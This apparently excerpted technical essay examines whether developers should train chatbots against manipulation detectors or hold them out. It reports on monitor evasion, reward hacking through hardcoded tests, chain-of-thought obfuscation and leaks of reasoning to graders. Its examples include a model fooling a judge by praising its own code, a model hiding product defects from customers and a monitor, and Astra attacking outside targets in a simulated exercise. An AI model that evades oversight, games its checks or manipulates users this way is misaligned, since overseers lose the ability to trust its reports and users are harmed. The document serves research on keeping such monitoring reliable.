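The update may have helped many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people a week, though many of them will have received good replies. A company needs a strong reason to leave a working fix unused at this scale.

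### An invented example: better behaviour, worse measurement

Training against a detector can reduce manipulation while also making the detector miss more of it. In an invented example, 2% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and the detector catches 90% of them and never flags a harmless one. After the developer trains against the detector, it flags only 0.2% of replies, but it catches just 40% of the manipulative ones, so the true rate has fallen from 2% to 0.2% / 0.4 = 0.5%. A developer who still assumes a catch rate of 90% will report 0.2% / 0.9 = 0.22%.

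| Per million replies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Developer's estimate of manipulative replies | 20,000 | 2,222 |

Users are much better off, with 15,000 fewer manipulative replies per million, but the developer's estimate is wrong by more than half. Anyone who wants to hold this detector out to keep measurement accurate has to explain why that accuracy justifies an additional 15,000 manipulative replies per million.

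One answer is that the developer can skip the training and instead run the detector on live conversations, blocking whatever it flags. Only the replies it misses would then reach users, which is 2,000 per million with the untrained model and 3,000 with the trained one. Training cut the total by three quarters but increased the number the detector misses, so it leaves users worse off if the developer was going to block flagged replies anyway.

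Blocking has its own drawbacks. The detector has to run on every reply, and at a more realistic false positive rate of 1% it would block about 9,800 harmless replies per million. The developer must also keep the filtered conversations out of later training data, or the detector will influence the next model.

The developer could instead train on the detector and then correct the estimate by having people label a random sample of replies. This costs more if training succeeds, because manipulative replies become rarer. Finding 100 of them would take a sample of about 5,000 replies before training, and 20,000 if training cut the rate to 0.5%. A second detector is cheaper to run, and it doesn't have to be very good. If it caught only 70% of manipulative replies before training and still catches 70% afterwards, it will flag 0.35% of all replies, and the developer can divide that by 0.7 to get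 the correct rate of 0.5%.

### The cost of waiting

A slower repair can end with a lower manipulation rate than training on the detector would and still expose users to more manipulation overall. Continuing the example, suppose the developer holds the detector out, spends eight weeks finding what causes the manipulation, and then brings the rate down to 0.3%. Training on the detector would have brought it down to 0.5% at once. With the slower route, users get 1.5 more manipulative replies per hundred during the eight weeks and 0.2 fewer per hundred afterwards. If traffic is steady, the lower rate takes 60 weeks to offset the extra manipulative replies, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. The slower route looks better if the fix also carries over to later models, as a corrected reward would.

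This calculation assumes that the manipulative model is already in use. When a company delays a new release, its users keep the old model, which may be better or worse than the new one. In April 2025 the earlier GPT-4o was less sycophantic than its replacement, so users lost little by going back to it. Waiting would have done users much more harm if OpenAI had found the same fault in a model that had been its only product for a year.

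Part of the delay would occur even if the detector were not held out. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was already working on emotional dependency but described its evaluations as not yet mature. The improved model followed eight weeks later, even though the company was free to train on what it found. OpenAI had to define the problem, write the guides and consult more than 170 clinicians. A company would have to do most of that work whichever repair it chose.

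A change to the system prompt can protect users in the meantime, and OpenAI made one within days of releasing the GPT-4o update. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. The company dealt with most of these problems through the system prompt on its own site and left the training fixes to later releases. That prompt doesn't protect people who reach the same model through another company's app. It also doesn't change the model's underlying behavior, so a developer still needs a lasting fix.

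### Labels and second detectors

Expert labels are expensive, and it seems wasteful to use them only for measurement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI's October update. A company with such a set could give half the labels to its training team and keep the rest for evaluation. If 10% of 500 labelled replies are manipulative, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. With 250 replies it is about 3.7, which is less precise but still useful. The larger problem is that the same experts labelled both halves, so whatever they tend to overlook will be missing from both.

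Separate tests reduce this problem, but someone has to build them, as OpenAI already does for some risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests for jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. In some of these tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. After it had finished training Astra, the company also built two tests of whether the model respects restrictions. Neither kind of test concerns manipulation, but both show that a large developer can build separate detectors when it thinks a risk is serious enough.

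The same card has an example of a separate test finding attacks that the company's own test did not. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking exercises and tempted it to cheat by attacking systems outside its task, but the model never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs of one version, Astra attacked outside targets. The two tests differ in several ways, and Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, so the results don't measure the same rate.

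### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat these traits now

Neither company leaves sycophancy or emotional reliance out of training. OpenAI trained Astra to keep stricter limits with users under 18. It must not take part in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. To test emotional reliance, the company runs long conversations between Astra and simulated users and counts how many of the model's replies comply with policy. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also says these tests helped it improve its models' safety, so the results have probably influenced training even if the scores never served as a reward.

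Anthropic has published two measures of sycophancy with conflicting results. Its post on users' wellbeing describes an audit in which one Claude model plays a user over dozens of messages and another grades the transcript. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the new models continue real conversations with older Claude models, some of which may have been sycophantic, and treat the earlier replies as their own. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of these conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

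The second test reveals a weakness that the audit score would have hidden, though it is deliberately hard and doesn't show how often these models flatter users in a fresh conversation. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer who trained against a sycophancy detector until the score reached zero might therefore produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right. Avoiding that risk is a reason to hold a detector out.

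### Legal pressure to fix what a detector finds

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

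Much of what a manipulation detector flags would not meet these conditions. A curiosity hook that keeps someone chatting for another minute probably does no significant harm. A chatbot that encourages a gambler to keep betting comes much closer to meeting the conditions. A developer often can't tell from a score which kind of behavior it has found, so its lawyers have reason to want both fixed.

A bad result also changes the company's legal position. When authorities set a fine under the Act, they must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently and what it did to limit the harm. If a report found that a model manipulates vulnerable users and the company left the service unchanged for months, that would look bad on both counts. The quickest response is to train on the detector that produced the report, which will then give a reassuring result the company can put on record.

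The ban does not require that response, however. It covers what the system does to people, so a company can comply by blocking replies, changing the reward or withdrawing the model. If a regulator later asks whether the fix worked, a company that held out a detector can give a better answer than one that trained on its only measure.

The law could also discourage companies from measuring manipulation at all, since a company that never runs a detector has no damaging report to explain. A company can guard against this by deciding before each test what it will do about a bad result and how soon, so that a held-out detector doesn't produce a list of known faults that nobody has to fix.

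### Training on principles and causes instead

A developer may be able to get much of the benefit of training without using the detector's scores. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns a different kind of misconduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios in which Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each took the unethical option:

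| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason more about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

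The last row matters most for a developer who wants to hold out a detector. Its training data are conversations in which a user is tempted to break a rule or evade oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice that follows the constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The model itself is never tempted, so the data look very little like the test. They still worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about 1/28 as much data. The reasoning in the replies seems to account for most of the effect. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, unethical choices rose to 19%.

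Training on test-like scenarios also made the test a worse measure. It lowered the test score, but Kutasov and colleagues found no matching improvement on audits they had held out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike the training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic relied on the broader methods. The researchers still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

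Nobody has shown that this carries over to manipulation of users, but a developer could try it without much effort. Suppose a judge finds that a companion app pleads with users who say goodbye. The developer could train the model on conversations in which a user asks how to stop a friend from leaving a party early, instead of penalising the pleas. In these conversations, the model would explain why making the friend feel guilty is unfair, and suggest saying honestly that it would be nice if they stayed. The data would contain no chatbot farewells, so the developer could still use the judge to test whether the training had reduced the pleading.

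Another option is to train on the situations that cause manipulation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal advice. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. People argued with Claude more often about relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people argued with it, compared with 9% where they did not. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial conversations in which users criticise Claude's first assessment or give a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution.

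On a later test built from real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim the new data caused this, since much else changed between the models. Anthropic also used the classifier's findings to choose what the training covered, although the classifier's scores were not the reward. Claude models graded both the training and the test, so the two sets of grades may share blind spots.

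Even with the advice data, the test was not fully held out. Kutasov and colleagues used scores on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios to compare many versions of their training data, which is a mild form of selection. They also checked the result with a broader audit, and the model trained on the advice data did best on that too. A developer who uses this method for manipulation would need a similar second check that nobody consults while choosing among the training sets.

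## Choosing which detectors to reserve and testing their independence

A held-out detector can fail even though nobody trains on it. It may miss the same manipulation as a detector used in training, because the two share a base model, a prompt, a set of labels or just a blind spot. Training may also change how the model writes, so that the held-out detector can no longer separate manipulative replies from harmless ones. Researchers call this feedback spillover. A company can look for shared blind spots before training by running its detectors on the same labelled replies, but it has to train a model to measure spillover.

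### Blind spots that detectors share

Suppose a company trains against judge A and holds out judge B, and each misses 20% of manipulative replies. Training pushes the model towards replies that A misses, so B's overall accuracy matters less than how many of A's misses it catches. If the judges err independently, B catches 80 of every 100 manipulative replies that A misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, B catches about 35.

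Language models used as judges can make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a known right choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to judging manipulation, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60.

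A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies hardly helps. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Changing the style of prompt may not help either. Among ten judges built on small open-weight models, those with different prompt styles shared as many errors on the same benchmark as those with the same style.

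*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) similarly found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

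A weaker judge can be the better one to reserve if it is less similar. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open-weight ones. In the example above, an open-weight judge B that missed 34% of manipulative replies overall would catch about 59 of every 100 that A missed. It would probably raise more false alarms, so people would have to review more flags.

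None of these judges was detecting manipulation, so the correlations between manipulation detectors could be higher or lower. Disputed labels make those correlations harder to measure, because if the label on a reply is wrong, every judge that classifies the reply correctly appears to make the same error.

### Aether's spillover experiment

In July 2026, researchers at Aether Research tested whether training against one detector damages others. They trained Qwen3-8B on the kind of coding problem that Taufeeque and colleagues had used, in which the model can see the test and hardcode its answer. Honest runs passed only about 60% of the tests, so hardcoding paid better. The reward was

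R − λP,

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible test and 0 otherwise, P is the detector's suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 1, a hack that the detector scores at 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that it scores at 0.2 earns 0.8. The researchers often used λ = 1, but also tried 0.5 and a penalty that rose from zero during the run, because they wanted some models to learn to hack.

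The study used six detectors. Haiku 3, an old Anthropic model, was the weak judge, with an AUROC of 0.90, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, at 0.99. Each judge had one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought. The other two detectors were probes, one for general deception and one for hardcoded solutions to these problems. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so any change in their accuracy came from what the trained model wrote.

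To measure evasion, the researchers tracked the average suspicion score of the hacks. To measure degradation, they used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the gap between the average scores of bad and good outputs in standard deviations:

d′ = (average score of bad outputs − average score of good outputs) / standard deviation of the scores.

If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A d′ of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance, a d′ of 1.25 to about 0.81, and a d′ of 3.75 to 0.996.

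When a model learned to evade one version of the weak judge, it usually evaded the other too. Two versions of a judge that differ only in whether they see the chain of thought are therefore not independent detectors. The strong judge was very hard to fool, and training against it seemed to make most other detectors better at telling hacks from honest code.

The effects between judges and probes were odder, since one would expect a judge that reads text and a probe that reads activations to fail separately. Training against a probe degraded every model judge quite strongly, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe, and training against the weak judge degraded the probes. The researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of these effects.

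A good detector can degrade by becoming suspicious of correct code, as one run shows. The researchers trained the model against the weak judge that read both reasoning and code, and the model began writing hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent. The weak judge's suspicion of the hacks fell to zero. The strong judge still rated the hacks as suspicious, but it began to rate correct code as suspicious too, probably because the model praised its correct code in the same way. The strong judge's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. On the bell-curve assumption, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest code, it would go from catching 98% of hacks to catching 35%. The weak judges and both probes ended at chance.

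A companion app could do something similar by adding "I only want what's best for you" to every reply, manipulative or not. The company would miss this if it checked only whether its held-out judge still flagged the known guilt appeals, so it has to score harmless replies as well.

Across the runs, training was more likely to lower a held-out detector's scores on hacks than to reduce its ability to rank hacks above honest code. If that holds up, a company can make many evaded detectors usable again by using fresh labels to choose a new threshold after training.

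The experiment was small, with one starting model, one environment and a few dozen runs, and nobody has run the same test with manipulation. Most detectors lost some accuracy even when no detector was in the reward, and the researchers subtracted this loss before comparing. Many error bars are wide. The strong judge was seldom fooled, and when it was, the score often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so the finding that whatever fools it also fools the weaker detectors depends on extrapolation. The evidence that spillover sometimes happens is stronger than the evidence for its size between any two detectors.

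### Spillover into the chain of thought

The chain of thought can fail as a reserved detector even when the judge used in training reads only the model's replies. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

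The RL update shows how the reinforcement happens. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the update is proportional to

A(o) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z)],

where A(o) is, as before, the reward relative to the average. It depends only on the output, but it multiplies the term for the reasoning as well. Suppose a companion app's reasoning sometimes includes "pleading will keep this user here" and sometimes "the user is leaving, so be warm", and pleas more often follow the former. Penalising pleas then makes the incriminating sentence rarer. That may be because the model has stopped planning to plead, or because it now pleads without writing the plan down.

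The paper introduces two mitigations for these problems and reports a better trade-off between readable reasoning and task performance than with ordinary training. The equation also suggests a partial remedy, applying the judge's penalty only to the output term and letting the task reward train the reasoning. This would not stop safe-looking habits from generalising.

A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor even when training uses no reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced a setup in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learns from invented documents to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a CoT monitor and a threat of shutdown if it detected the concealment, but gave no examples of disguised reasoning. The model still became less explicit about its strategy, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive denials. Training designed to make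 reasoning more informative later raised this to 93.1%, and the model also denied defects less often. Hiding defects from customers is much closer to manipulation than hardcoding a test is.

### Choosing a varied reserve

To choose which detectors to reserve, the company should start by listing every signal that already shapes the model, including reward models, judges, data filters, human ratings, the written guides that raters follow, and any scores it uses to choose between checkpoints. For each signal, the company should note the base model, the prompt or definition, who supplied the labels, and how much of the conversation the signal covers.

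The reserve should then differ from that list in what it observes. For a company that trains against a judge of single replies, the options look roughly like this:

| Reserved detector | What it adds | How it could fail with the trained-on judge |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge of single replies | A second opinion | Most blind spots are probably shared |
| A judge of whole conversations | Pressure that builds over many turns | Same definition or labels |
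| A monitor of the chain of thought | Plans and stated motives | Training on outputs changes the reasoning |
| An activation probe | Signs that never reach the wording | Labels from the same source; changes in the model's writing |
| An experiment with people | Effects on beliefs and choices | Little in common, but it also counts honest persuasion |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* offers some support for Nanda's expectation that a fresh probe would still work after training. A probe fitted from scratch to the trained model separated harmful text from benign text about as well as one fitted to the original model. However, some later layers became harder to probe when the researchers kept refitting the probe during training.

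An experiment with people is the most independent option and the most expensive. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, with people who read static cards arguing for one side. Among those who began on the opposite side, the shares who switched were:

| Topic | After reading cards | After talking to the model |
|---|---|---|
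| Public policy | 31% | 46% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% |
| Health | 46% | 41% |

The company would need to run its experiment on the subjects its users bring to the chatbot, because an effect in finance is weak evidence of one in health. Country also matters, since participants in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Such an experiment needs about 375 eligible people per version to give the company the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in switching from 46% to 36% between two versions of a model. Detecting a fall to 41% takes about 1,540 per version. An experiment of this size is practical before a major release, but not for every checkpoint.

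### A pilot before the main run

Because spillover is hard to predict, the company should measure it on a small model first. A pilot for manipulation could go as follows:

1. Pick a task in which a small model will learn to manipulate, and in which staff can tell without using any of the detectors. The failed bookings that Williams and colleagues used would do, since staff know that no ticket exists and can look for replies that hide this or steer the user away.
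2. Train copies against each detector that the main run will use, plus some copies with no detector in the reward. Repeat each condition with several random seeds.
3. Have people label a sample of replies from before and after training, without telling them which is which or showing them any scores.
4. Run every reserved detector on these replies, and calculate the average score of the manipulative ones, the average score of the harmless ones, and d′.
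5. Run each probe both on the trained model and on a frozen copy of the original, to find out whether the writing or the activations changed.

One run per condition is not enough, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different rates of cheating. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* includes two monitors that estimate how early in its reasoning a model has settled on its final answer, on the theory that a model settles early when it cheats. The researchers trained three models against each monitor, changing only the seed. All six models ended with a median monitor score of zero, but they cheated on 9%, 13%, 16%, 88%, 93% and 94% of their answers.

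The same paper shows why a detector needs testing under the exact conditions of the main run. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.775 when it read activations at the end of the model's code. During training, the probe instead read them after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully, and its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. The probe had therefore never worked at the position used in training. A manipulation judge could fail in the same way if the company validates it on single replies and then gives it forty-message conversations.

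With 100 manipulative and 100 harmless replies, a d′ of 2 has a margin of error of about 0.34, so a fall from 2 to 1.5 is about the smallest that a pilot this size could detect. If the manipulative replies score lower but d′ holds, the company can keep the detector and plan to reset its threshold. If d′ falls well below its level in the copies trained without a detector, the detector is a poor choice for the reserve. If none of the copies learned to manipulate, the pilot has not tested evasion, and the company should lower the penalty or increase the incentive to manipulate.

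Before the main run starts, the company should write down the pilot's results, the exact version and prompt of each reserved detector, and the fall in d′ at which it will stop trusting a detector. Otherwise, a team that gets a bad reading can decide afterwards that the detector must have degraded. The pilot can't establish how well the detectors will work on a much larger model, which may find tactics that a small one never tries, so the company still needs fresh labels for the main model's outputs.

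### Accuracy when people disagree about the labels

A manipulation pilot depends on human labels, and a detector's error rates can be no more certain than those labels.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers testing detectors of strategic deception have a similar problem because they lack examples they can confidently label. Strategic deception here means that a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door may intend to mislead its owner about needing the toilet, or may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. To tell which, one would have to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model that deceives because its prompt puts it in a fictional scenario may only be role-playing. A prompt also sometimes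 seems to change what a model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is sincere in context.

All three problems affect manipulation when the definition requires intent. A companion app that pleads with users may have a plan to keep them, or it may have picked up a habit. If its system prompt says that it has feelings, "I need you" could count as honest. Varying the situation gives some evidence about whether the app has a plan. If it pleads with lonely users but not with busy ones, its pleading depends on the user, although a habit could also depend on such cues.

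A definition based on how the reply affects the user's judgement avoids much of this. Smith and colleagues themselves set sycophancy aside, because developers can measure it from behaviour without establishing intent. Role-play is still a problem, because the easiest way to collect manipulative replies is to instruct a model to manipulate. A detector that catches those replies may miss the subtler kind that a model produces unprompted, so the company should report the detector's accuracy on each kind separately.

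Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as taking labels from the chain of thought, training models to deceive on purpose, and collecting cases from real use. They think each helps but none is enough. Labels from the chain of thought have an extra drawback for a held-out detector, because output training may have changed the reasoning they come from.

Even with an agreed definition, some replies have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that the usual method reduces several people's ratings to one "gold" label per item, although more than one rating may be correct, and that the way researchers ask for ratings can distort the validation of a judge. Suppose six of ten people call a reply manipulative. The gold label is then "manipulative", and a judge that answers "not manipulative" is marked wrong even though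 four people agree with it. It would be better to let raters choose both answers when both are defensible, and to report the judge's error rates separately for replies on which raters agree and replies on which they disagree.

The company can then calculate a range instead of a single figure. Suppose a detector flags 12% of replies. If only the clear cases count as manipulative, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 8%, so the corrected estimate is (12% − 8%) / (80% − 8%) = 5.6%. If disputed cases count too, the rates are 70% and 3%, and the estimate is 13.4%. These figures are invented, but a gap this large would be unsurprising. A change between two models that appears under both definitions is much easier to trust than either figure alone.

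How the company picks replies for labelling also affects the result. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on two sets of replies. The harder set relied heavily on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it could reveal little about cues that both versions miss. If the company instead edits replies until the judge no longer flags them, the edited replies are often so mild that people no longer agree they are manipulative, so counting them all as misses exaggerates how much the judge misses.

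A company with two fairly independent detectors can estimate how many manipulative replies both miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 of detector A's flags and 60 of detector B's, and 48 replies are on both lists. B found 48 of A's 80, or 60%. If B found the same share of all manipulative replies, there are about 100 in total. Together the detectors found 92, so about 8 were missed by both. If the detectors tend to miss the same replies, the overlap is larger than it would be if they were independent and the true number of misses is higher, so the company should treat the 8 as a minimum.

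## Preventing leaks into training and making the commitment credible

A company can accidentally spoil even a well-chosen reserved detector if the detector's scores, or the text it reads, reach the training process. The best evidence on how easily this happens concerns the chain of thought. OpenAI and, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on, Anthropic have tried to hide their models' reasoning from the graders that supply rewards, so that training doesn't teach the models to make that reasoning look better. Both companies later disclosed that some of it had reached the graders.

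### Anthropic's disclosures

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a draft report arguing that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its developer's work. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, including that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about scheming, deception or other misbehaviour. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

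In the final version of its report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. This was hardly a leak, because the company had no strict policy against such training, and METR's questions revealed internal miscommunications about it.

The later cases were technical errors. Redwood Research describes one in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 that exposed less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a larger error, which gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected episodes came from computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

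Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader does harm only if the reasoning changes the score. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet will ignore the reasoning. But in some of the affected episodes, the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores outputs by how good they seem and could easily give a lower score for an admission of cheating.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance in maths, so it probably wasn't using a private code in that reasoning. In a test where a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. That suggests slightly better control over what its reasoning reveals, though a more capable model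 might have gained that control without any leak. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk that training had spoiled its alignment evaluations. It also wrote that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood's main criticism is that the 8% error was at least the second of its kind, and that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the first. Redwood adds that protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority because Anthropic's risk report relied little on it, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts of its safety case that matter most. A manipulation detector could easily be a low priority too, in which case it might not get that extra care.

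Even a thorough search can miss a leak that nobody asked about. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 access to the whole training codebase and had it study the code of every RL environment, scoring each from 0 to 100 for whether it encouraged a model to seek power. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives 18 as the highest score, excluding a few environments where the grader failed to run. Some of the code Opus 4.5 read presumably contained the error that exposed the chain of thought, but the instructions asked only about power-seeking. The same method with a different question might have found the error two months earlier.

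### OpenAI's scan of its past training

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, ran it over earlier training runs, and found that some graders had seen the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes. Even well-informed outsiders had missed the problem. Redwood itself had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding it, partly because the company's models described their own misbehaviour so openly.

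OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The main evidence was that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the affected graders' rewards, and that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

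Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. It still worries about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those cases. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million (the review gives ten times that, apparently by mistake). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change noticeably. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so comparing graders can't rule out a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning.

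OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let the chain of thought affect the reward. All but one of them had more affected samples than any of its released models, and the properties OpenAI tracked did not change. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for those properties but suspects that others, such as rare admissions of bad motives, could disappear sooner.

The same difficulty would arise with manipulation. If a company discovers that a reserved judge influenced 1.5% of rewards, it can't rely on stable average accuracy to show that the judge still works. A chatbot may have stopped making only the kind of guilt appeal that the judge catches most reliably. The company would have to compare catch rates for each tactic on newly labeled examples, and for rare tactics it may not have enough examples to detect a change.

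### The routes a leak can take

A chain of thought is unusually easy to leak because it sits in the same transcript as the reply, and an engineer who passes the whole transcript to a grader has leaked it. A manipulation judge runs only when someone calls it, so simple wiring mistakes should be rarer. Its prompt, labels and test conversations can still travel, and each of the routes below has a precedent at Anthropic:

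| Route | What happened at Anthropic | Equivalent for a manipulation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Graders could see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes | Someone pastes the judge's instructions into a grader's prompt |
| Data filters | Filters that could read the reasoning selected some of Mythos Preview's supervised training data | A filter drops conversations that the judge flags |
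| Older models | Mythos Preview learned from earlier models' transcripts, in a line going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning | A new chatbot imitates an old one that the company trained against the judge |
| Published tests | Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes played a deceptive AI, probably because they had trained on transcripts from published research | The judge's test conversations appear on the web |
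| Staff | Monitoring results prompted new training environments for Mythos Preview | Engineers write training examples about whatever the judge flagged |

The third route is the easiest to overlook, because a company can follow its rule with the current model and still inherit a breach from an earlier one. A detector built this year may be new to the current model but resemble one used to train its predecessors. Redwood Research thinks this inheritance, along with spillover from ordinary training on outputs, could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading did, and warns against focusing only on the accidents.

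For published tests, the usual protection is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in each test file so that developers can find the file in their training data and remove it. Anthropic excludes public test sets this way. The protection fails when someone quotes a test conversation without the string, which is quite likely if the conversation contains a striking example of chatbot manipulation that people want to share.

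Anthropic controls leaks through staff with a structure borrowed from ordinary machine learning, where developers keep separate data for training, for choosing between methods, and for the final test. Its monitors and audits are the final test, and staff don't train against them or use them to tune a fix. When either finds a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and test repairs on that evaluation. The training data for the better behaviour come from a third source.

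In a companion app, for example, a reserved judge might detect guilt appeals at the end of conversations. Staff would then write 50 farewell conversations that provoke these appeals and use them to compare repairs. The training data could be advice conversations like those suggested earlier, with no chatbot farewells. When the repair is ready, the company would run the reserved judge on new conversations. The only information passed from the judge to the training would be that guilt appeals occur.

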